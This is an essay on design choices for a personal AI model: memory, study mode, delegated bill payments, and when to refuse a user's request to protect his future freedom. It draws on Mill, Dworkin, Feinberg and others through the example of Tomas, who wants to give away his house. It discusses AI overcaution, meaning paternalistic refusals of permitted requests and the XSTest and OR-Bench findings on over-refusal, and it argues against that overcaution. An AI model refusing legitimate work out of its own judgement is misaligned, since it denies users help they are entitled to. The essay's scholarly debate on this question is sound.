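With memory switched on, an assistant keeps notes about a user from one conversation to the next. There is a good case for having it on, since Tomas would otherwise have to explain the frozen account every time. But he would not easily notice its effects. If the assistant has noted that he "prefers not to deal with money", it may stop mentioning money, and he will never learn why. Ding and colleagues want users to be able to correct an assistant's long-term memory. The assistant should mention a note when it acts on it, because Tomas can't correct a note he hasn't come across, and deleting it later won't bring back the conversations it prevented.

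A study mode gives hints and asks questions instead of just answering. It should be off for Tomas until he wants it. On a school account it should probably be on, given how pupils who practised with ready-made answers did afterwards. Deciding who can switch it off is awkward, though. If his granddaughter, who is 16, can leave study mode with one click, she will do so the night before a deadline. If only her teacher can switch it off, it is a rule rather than a default. She might prefer to lock it on herself for an hour.

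The spending limit should start low, because Tomas can raise it in a moment if he gets an extra prompt, but a limit that is too high may cost him money he can't recover. It shouldn't be so low that he has to approve every grocery order and stops reading the requests.

Data export matters because it lets a user leave the company. A file of three thousand conversations would hardly help Tomas do that. He needs a page his daughter could use, listing each bill, the account that pays it, the date and whom to call. A user who never changes a setting won't ask for an export either, so the assistant could send this page every few months without being asked.

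### The bills that Tomas delegates

Suppose Tomas tells the assistant to pay the gas, water, phone and council tax bills whenever they fall due. Heitzig and Potham show that an assistant using their measure would commit in advance to how it will respond, because people can plan better when they know what it will do. This is a reason to state arrangements like Tomas's exactly. For example, his assistant might commit to paying the gas bill on the third of each month up to £150, and to asking him about any higher bill.

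A user who has twelve bills a month and confirms each one will see 144 prompts a year, nearly all about things they have already decided. If the assistant asks only about new payees, changed bank details and unusually large amounts, the user might see half a dozen a year and is much more likely to read them. Each prompt should name the payee and the sum and explain what is unusual, because the user could answer "Approve payment?" without learning anything.

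Every prompt also needs a default, since Tomas may not reply. Suppose a £170 gas bill arrives while he is in hospital for a fortnight. The assistant should pay it if he doesn't reply, because waiting could lead to a late fee, and the supplier can credit his account if the bill turns out to be wrong. If a builder's invoice for £900 arrives with new bank details, the assistant should not pay until he replies, because the details may be a fraudster's and an honest builder can wait two weeks. Tomas should agree to both rules when he sets up the payments, so that the assistant doesn't have to guess what his silence means.

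An instruction can also outlast the reason for it. Once a year the assistant could send him a list of everything it pays, with a way to stop each payment. If he ignores the list, the assistant should keep paying for his gas. It should also continue his monthly gift to the hospice, because he chose to make it and an unanswered message is no sign that he has changed his mind. But it should let a free trial end before it becomes a paid subscription, because he agreed only to the trial and can subscribe later if he misses it.

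## Refusals justified by the user's future freedom

Unlike a subscription, some things Tomas might ask for cannot be cancelled. Suppose his son lives with two children in a small rented flat, and Tomas asks the assistant to help him sign his house over to the son irrevocably. Tomas means to go on living there, but he could not take the house back, and he might have to leave if his son sold it, got divorced or went bankrupt.

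An assistant that aims at Tomas's welfare might refuse because he would probably end up worse off. An assistant that aims at capabilities cannot refuse for that reason, but it seems able to refuse because the gift would take away too much of his future freedom. If that is a good reason to refuse, aiming at capabilities allows much of the overruling it was supposed to prevent.

### One choice against many

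The argument for refusing has four premises:

1. A person's freedom in the future matters as much as their freedom now.
2. By signing the house over, Tomas would use his freedom once and lose many later choices, such as selling the house, letting a room or borrowing against it to pay for care.
3. If the assistant refuses, he keeps those choices.
4. An assistant that aims at capabilities should do whatever leaves him with the most freedom over his life as a whole.

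So the assistant should refuse, whether or not the gift is wise.

The third premise is the easiest to doubt. A solicitor would prepare the papers, so a refusal may only cost Tomas a fee and delay the gift by a few weeks. It would preserve his choices only if he had no other way to make the gift, or didn't know of one. The argument is therefore strongest for the users who depend most on the assistant, who are also the people a refusal interferes with most.

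### Mill's slave

The best-known precedent for this argument is an exception the philosopher John Stuart Mill made in *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that nobody may compel an adult to do something merely for the adult's own good, but he approved of the law's refusal to recognise a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery. He argued that the principle of freedom does not require that anyone "should be free not to be free," because we leave people alone out of concern for their liberty, and a man who sells himself gives up all later use of it.

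Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism* (1972), thought Mill was partly wrong about the man who contracts himself into slavery. The man chooses freely, and he may be right that the contract best serves his interests. Dworkin thought the main reason not to allow it was to protect the man's ability to make choices later. He drew from this what he called a very narrow principle, that paternalism is justified only "to preserve a wider range of freedom" for the person concerned.

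Dworkin found two arguments against paternalism in Mill. One is the utilitarian argument that people usually know their own interests best, so compulsion tends to do more harm than good. This supports only a presumption against paternalism, because the facts might turn out otherwise. The other is that choosing is valuable in itself, however unwise the choice. Dworkin noticed that this second argument, though it seems stronger, allows more paternalism than one might suspect. Anyone who values choice that highly has a reason to stop people from destroying their ability to choose.

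In *Weak Paternalism*, a discussion of Mill on The Victorian Web, the philosopher C. L. Ten observes that people give up some freedom in every contract, often for money or comfort, and that Mill had no objection. Mill thought Mormon polygamy violated the principle of liberty, but he still opposed intervening against it because the women had married voluntarily. Slavery is different because the slave gives up freedom completely and permanently. Tomas's gift is closer to an ordinary contract, since he would lose his choices about one asset but could still work, travel and spend his savings.

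Ten also distinguishes between forbidding an arrangement and declining to enforce it. He imagines a man who sells himself, comes to hate his condition after a few years and stops obeying. If the law upheld the contract, it would be helping the owner harm someone who no longer consents. The law can refuse to do that without preventing anyone from choosing to serve a master for life. Ten would even have the courts enforce a limited kind of "slavery" contract if it had to be renewed often.

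His distinction helps with the user's power to take back the accounts that the assistant manages. Suppose this power worries Tomas and he asks to give it up for good. The company can stop mentioning it and let him ignore his accounts for the rest of his life, but it need not lock him out if he later changes his mind. A promise to leave him in peace for a year, renewable each January, would give him nearly everything he wanted.

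The house is a harder case because the courts, not the company, would enforce the gift. They would also have good reason to, since by then Tomas's son might have moved his children to a new school.

### Insurance against irreversible decisions

Dworkin looked for a justification that would cover more than slavery. He suggested that rational people, knowing that they are sometimes irrational, ignorant or weak-willed, would agree in advance to certain restrictions, much as they take out insurance. He thought they would be most willing to insure themselves against decisions that are far-reaching, potentially dangerous and irreversible. All three features matter. Learning chess is fairly irreversible, because a competent player finds the game hard to give up, but it does not put the player's whole way of life at risk.

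Mill similarly argued in his *Principles of Political Economy* that we should presume people are the best judges of their own interests, but less so when someone tries "to decide irrevocably now" what will be best for them in the distant future. They have no experience of that future, and by the time they do, they will not be able to correct the decision. Tomas, who is 61, does not know what care he will need at 80, or how well he will get on with his son after living with him for ten years.

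Dworkin derived only mild measures from this argument, although it looks like support for refusing. Even for suicide, he thought rational people would reject an absolute prohibition and accept a waiting period, like the one some couples must go through before a divorce. He also imagined a board of a psychologist and a person chosen by the applicant. The board would have to meet the applicant, but the applicant would not need its approval. Dworkin put the burden of proof on the authorities and required them to use the least restrictive means, even at great expense.

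If rational people would accept no more than a delay before suicide, they would hardly agree to a ban on giving away a house. Dworkin's argument therefore supports an assistant that slows Tomas down, but not one that refuses him permanently.

### Harming one's later self

The legal scholar Donald Regan (not the philosopher Tom Regan) came closer to the fourth premise, that the assistant should maximize freedom over a whole life. Pope (2002), in *A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism*, cites Regan in connection with the idea of weighing people's choices against their future ability to choose, instead of against their welfare. For example, a law requiring motorcyclists to wear helmets takes away a little freedom on every ride but prevents injuries that would take away much more.

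Regan had another argument, which Ten examines in detail. He proposed that a motorcyclist who rides without a helmet, is badly hurt, and loses his old attitude to risk is, in the relevant respect, a different person from the careless rider he used to be. If so, the rider has harmed somebody else, and even Mill allowed the state to prevent harm to others. By this reasoning, if Tomas wished at 75 that he had kept the house, he would be the victim of the earlier self who gave it away.

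Ten's objection is that people rarely change in every respect at once. The injured man may still have the friends, plans and promises he had before the accident. If the state fines the rider to protect the later self, it also takes money from someone who had promised it to a friend and has done nothing wrong. Similarly, an assistant that refused Tomas to protect the man of 75 would also be refusing a father who wants to house his grandchildren, and who may still want that at 75.

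A stranger problem is that, by this argument, the state could prevent accidents that injure riders but not those that kill them instantly, because a rider who dies instantly leaves no later self to be harmed. In *Paternalism, Freedom, Identity, and Commitment* (1983), a revised version of the essay, Donald Regan wrote that he had reached no general conclusions in which he had much confidence.

### Commitments and sums

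Marriage, parenthood and a vocation also close off options, but a defender of refusing can reply that they open up just as many. Marriage, for example, lets two people share a life in a way they could not if either might leave at any moment.

This is true, but it applies to Tomas's gift as well. His son may be unwilling to move his family into a house that Tomas could take back. If so, the gift is valuable to him partly because Tomas can't revoke it. Being able to make a binding commitment is a capability too, and an assistant that blocked every irrevocable act would take it away.

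Freedom at different times also has no common measure. Suppose we give the decision about the house a weight of 1, and each later year in which Tomas could still sell or let it a weight of 0.1. If he is 61 and has twenty years to live, refusing takes away 1 unit of freedom and preserves 2, so the assistant should refuse. If he is 80 and has eight years to live, refusing preserves only 0.8, so it should help. I made these weights up, but any calculation like this makes the assistant readier to help people give away their homes as they get older, although an 80-year-old would find it harder to recover from a mistake. Nobody can say which weight is right either, and if each later year counts for 0.04, the assistant should help Tomas at 61 too.

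Sen's partial ranking offers a reply, because we don't need exact weights to see that somebody who destroys his ability to decide anything loses more freedom than he uses. The argument for refusing therefore still holds for slavery, and perhaps for highly addictive drugs. It doesn't hold for the house, because reasonable people would disagree about how to weigh one important decision against many smaller ones.

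### Sovereign adults and open futures

The objections so far accept that the assistant should try to increase Tomas's freedom. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg (1983) rejected that assumption. *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy* compares a person's authority over their own life to a sovereign state's authority over its territory. Such sovereignty is a right, unlike the home rule that a central government may grant to a region, which is a privilege the government can withdraw. An assistant that carried out Tomas's decisions only if they left him enough options would be granting him home rule.

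A sovereign state may also give away some of its sovereignty, as Feinberg says the United Kingdom did when it recognised India's independence. By analogy, an adult may close off part of his own future. However, Feinberg pointed out that other countries may step in when a state sets out to exterminate part of its population, because the victims are people with rights of their own. A person's desires and organs have no such rights, so nobody may step in on their behalf. Regan's argument about later selves can therefore justify intervention only if the stages of a life are separate people.

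Feinberg said that he could not prove this doctrine and that the boundaries of a person's domain are obscure. But in a later work, quoted by Pope, he says that interfering with an autonomous person for the sake of their future options violates their sovereignty just as much as interfering for the sake of their health. Future options are part of a person's good, so the argument for refusing Tomas is a welfare argument after all. Arneson (1980), in *Mill versus paternalism*, distinguishes freedom, the opportunity to act on one's desires, from autonomy, the right to make voluntary choices about one's own life and take responsibility for them. Paternalism can increase a person's freedom, but it always reduces their autonomy.

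*Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* explains that Feinberg accepted that the law has a good reason to prevent people from harming themselves when their choice is less than substantially voluntary. According to Pope, Feinberg also once claimed that paternalistic reasons have no weight, but by the end of his four-volume work on the limits of the criminal law, he thought they always have some weight, though rarely enough to override a person's autonomy.

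Feinberg also thought that children have a right to an open future. In a 1980 essay, he argued that some rights must be held in trust for a child, who is too young to exercise them but can lose them if adults close off her options too early. If Tomas's nine-year-old granddaughter asked the assistant to help her give up mathematics for good, it would have reason to keep that option open so that she could decide as an adult whether to close it. If the assistant protected Tomas's options in the same way, it would be treating him as a child who never becomes old enough to decide.

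### Whether declining to help is paternalism

A developer might answer that none of this applies, since the assistant would not be interfering with Tomas. He can sign whatever he likes, and the assistant only declines to help. Dworkin's definition of paternalism requires interference with a person's liberty of action, so it does not cover this refusal. Dworkin explicitly set aside measures such as giving people goods instead of cash in case they don't buy what they need.

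The philosopher Seana Shiffrin proposed a broader definition of paternalism in 2000 that includes omissions. On her account, someone acts paternalistically when they substitute their judgement for another person's, on a matter that is rightly that person's to control, because they think their own is better. Whether a refusal is paternalistic therefore depends on the reason for it. The designers are being paternalistic if they have the assistant decline because people like Tomas tend to regret such gifts, but not if they have it decline because it makes mistakes in property documents.

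Shiffrin's definition seems the better one for assistants. A neighbour who dislikes the plan can refuse to drive Tomas to the solicitor, because the car and the time are the neighbour's own. A company that sells Tomas an assistant to carry out his instructions has less claim to withhold that help whenever the company disagrees with him, and one company rule affects millions of people. Refusing still needs a justification, though it is milder paternalism than blocking a payment because Tomas can look for help elsewhere.

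### The baseline problem

Under the replacement condition in London and Heidari's model, a helper must not take away any of the best lives open to Tomas without leaving him one at least as good on all his values. Whether a refusal breaks this condition depends on what we count as his resources beforehand, so the model does not settle whether a refusal takes anything away from him.

Suppose he rates his life at 3 for security and 1 for family if he keeps the house, and at 1 for security and 3 for family if he gives it away. Neither life beats the other, so both belong to M, the set of lives that he has reason to choose between. There are then three possibilities:

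| Is the assistant's help already among his resources? | Can he make the gift another way? | What a refusal does |
|---|---|---|
| No | Either | It leaves his options as they were, so it meets the condition whatever the reason for it |
| Yes | Yes, through a solicitor | It costs him a fee and some time |
| Yes | No | It removes the life rated 1 and 3, and so violates the condition |

London and Heidari count an AI system as a resource if, for example, the person could buy access to it. This suggests that Tomas's assistant is already among his resources, but it is less clear that every service the software could perform is too. A refusal would take nothing from Tomas if the company had never helped anyone give away a house, but it would take something away if the company had stopped doing so last month. The same refusal would then be permissible from one company and impermissible from another.

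That makes some sense, because people plan around the help they are used to. It would be odd, though, if a company could avoid criticism just by being unhelpful from the beginning. A reasonable baseline is the help that the company's statements lead users to expect. If it advertises help with household paperwork, help with a deed is among Tomas's resources unless the company has said otherwise. This gives developers a reason to publish what their assistants refuse to do. It doesn't show that a refusal announced in advance is right, because London and Heidari's two conditions only rule out making people's options worse. London and Heidari describe assistance as meritorious, but the conditions don't require anyone to provide it.

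### Risks to the user alone

An assistant designed to maximize people's power would sometimes refuse them for the sake of their future freedom. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham consider a system that can give a person the means to harm themselves. Having the means increases the person's power for a while, but using them could reduce it permanently. They conjecture, without a formal analysis, that the system would provide the means only if it believed the person would most probably come to no harm. It would be even more reluctant to provide the means of harming others.

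Their formula suggests how cautious it might be. Suppose some information would raise Tomas's power from 3 bits to 3.5, but with probability p he would have an accident that reduced it to 0. If the system simply averaged the bits, it would provide the information as long as p was below one in seven. But Heitzig and Potham's system compares averages of 2^(−power), where a lower number is better, and this gives bad outcomes extra weight. With the settings for aversion to risk and inequality at 1, and looking at a single later moment, it would provide the information only if

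(1 − p) × 2^(−3.5) + p × 2^0 < 2^(−3)

which means that p must be below about 4%. The limit would be the same whether the information was about the hobby of a lifetime or a passing whim, because the formula treats all goals alike.

Developers' written rules give more weight to what the person wants. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to weigh welfare against autonomy when someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, and generally to favour autonomy. Anthropic also wants Claude to tell users what it cannot help with, so they can seek help elsewhere, and to direct them to emergency services when a life is at risk. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI told its assistant not to encourage or enable self-harm. If someone seemed in imminent danger, the assistant was to address the danger in the conversation but not contact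 anyone on its own initiative.

If an assistant refuses to help Tomas but tells him he can look elsewhere, the assistant cannot justify the refusal by the choices it preserves, because he remains free to give them up with someone else's help. Declining to take part is easier to defend than trying to stop him, but it also protects him less, so the future-freedom argument gives it little support.

Assistants have also refused requests that only looked dangerous. In *XSTest* (2023), Röttger and colleagues collected 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. In *OR-Bench* (2024), Cui and colleagues tested models on a much larger set of such prompts and found that models that refused more of the harmful requests generally also refused more of the harmless ones. The models in both studies are now old. Neither study focused on people who understand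 and accept a risk to themselves, as an experienced climber does. Developers would need to test those cases separately, because they are more likely to hear about an accident than about a climb that someone gave up for lack of information.

### When to refuse

The parts of the future-freedom argument that survive these objections suggest a test. An assistant should refuse for the sake of the user's future freedom only if all four of these conditions hold:

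1. The act would be impossible or very difficult to undo.
2. It would destroy, or seriously endanger, a basic capability, such as being alive, having a home or being able to make decisions.
3. There is evidence, apart from the unwisdom of the request, that the person has not decided freely and with a clear view of the facts.
4. No milder response would protect them, such as information, a delay or a referral to someone who can help.

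Mill's and Dworkin's remarks on irrevocable decisions support the first condition. The second limits refusals to losses of freedom like that of a person who sells himself into slavery, so it does not justify refusing help with decisions about marriage or careers. The fourth is Dworkin's principle of the least restrictive alternative.

The third condition comes from Feinberg's exception for choices that are not voluntary enough, and it protects Tomas the most. Ten lists three kinds of defect in a decision: ignorance of the relevant facts, lack of control because of grief, distress or addiction, and undue influence from someone else. Evidence of a defect has to come from outside the request. Otherwise, an assistant could treat any decision it disliked as proof that the person was not thinking clearly.

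Pope defends a stronger kind of paternalism, which can override even choices made with substantial autonomy. But he too requires strong evidence of significant harm, a high probability that the interference will work, and no better alternative. If Tomas can go to a solicitor, refusing to help with his house fails the last two conditions.

The table applies the test to three requests.

| | Signing over the house | A solo winter climb | An acute crisis |
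|---|---|---|---|
| **Hard to undo?** | Yes | Yes, if he is killed or badly injured | Yes |
| **Basic capability at stake?** | Possibly his home | His life, at some risk | His life |
| **Evidence of a defective decision?** | Some | None | Strong |
| **Would a milder response do?** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Response** | Explain, pause, then help | Help, with safety information | Refuse the means and keep talking |

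Tomas, who wants to give away his house, is recently bereaved, and grief is on Ten's list. But grief alone can't disqualify him, because then a widower could make no important decision for a year. The assistant should explain in a few sentences what he would lose and ask why he wants to give the house away. If he mainly wants his grandchildren to have it one day, he could leave it to the family in his will, which he can change. If his son needs certainty now, a solicitor may be able to secure Tomas a right to live there for life. The solicitor should see Tomas without his son present.

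If Tomas still wants to make an outright gift two weeks later, the assistant should help him prepare the papers. Mill allowed us to stop someone who is about to cross a bridge they don't know is unsafe, if there is no time to warn them. Ten adds that if the person then condemns our interference, it was still justified, but a second interference would not be. Likewise, one pause is enough for Tomas unless the assistant learns something new. For example, if his messages begin to read as though his son had dictated them, the assistant has a reason to wait longer, because the request may not be Tomas's own.

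Suppose Tomas has climbed for thirty years and asks for help planning a solo route along an icy ridge in January. Dworkin thought people are entitled to take some very great risks with their own lives, and that banning mountaineering could take away something central to how a person sees himself. London and Heidari say society can reasonably take steps against climbing steep mountains without safety gear, but only where the conditions for justified paternalism hold. Those conditions don't hold here, because Tomas knows the danger. The assistant should help with the route, go through the avalanche forecast with him and suggest he tell his daughter when to expect him back. If he had never worn crampons, it should tell him plainly how dangerous that makes the climb and recommend a guide.

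Ten warns that we judge risks by how much we admire the activity. Many people would let a mountaineer risk death but force a driver to wear a seat belt, although the driver may hate seat belts more than these people realize. Designers can guard against this bias by imagining an equally risky pastime that they find pointless. If they would refuse help with that pastime but not with the one they admire, they are enforcing their own tastes.

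Suppose Tomas writes late one night that he cannot go on without his wife, and asks how much of her leftover medicine would kill him. All four conditions hold. He would lose every later choice, and his message is evidence of great distress. A milder response would not be enough, because he could use the information about the dose to kill himself before anyone reached him. The assistant should withhold it but keep talking to him, because ending the conversation would leave him alone with the medicine. It should ask whether he is safe at the moment, give him the numbers of the emergency services and a crisis line, and encourage him to ring his daughter.

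A settled wish to die, expressed over many months of serious illness, may not satisfy the third condition. But an assistant cannot establish from messages that a wish is settled, whereas doctors can examine the person, treat their pain and speak to them repeatedly. So the assistant should still withhold the means of suicide. It can tell the person what the law allows where they live and which doctors they can talk to.
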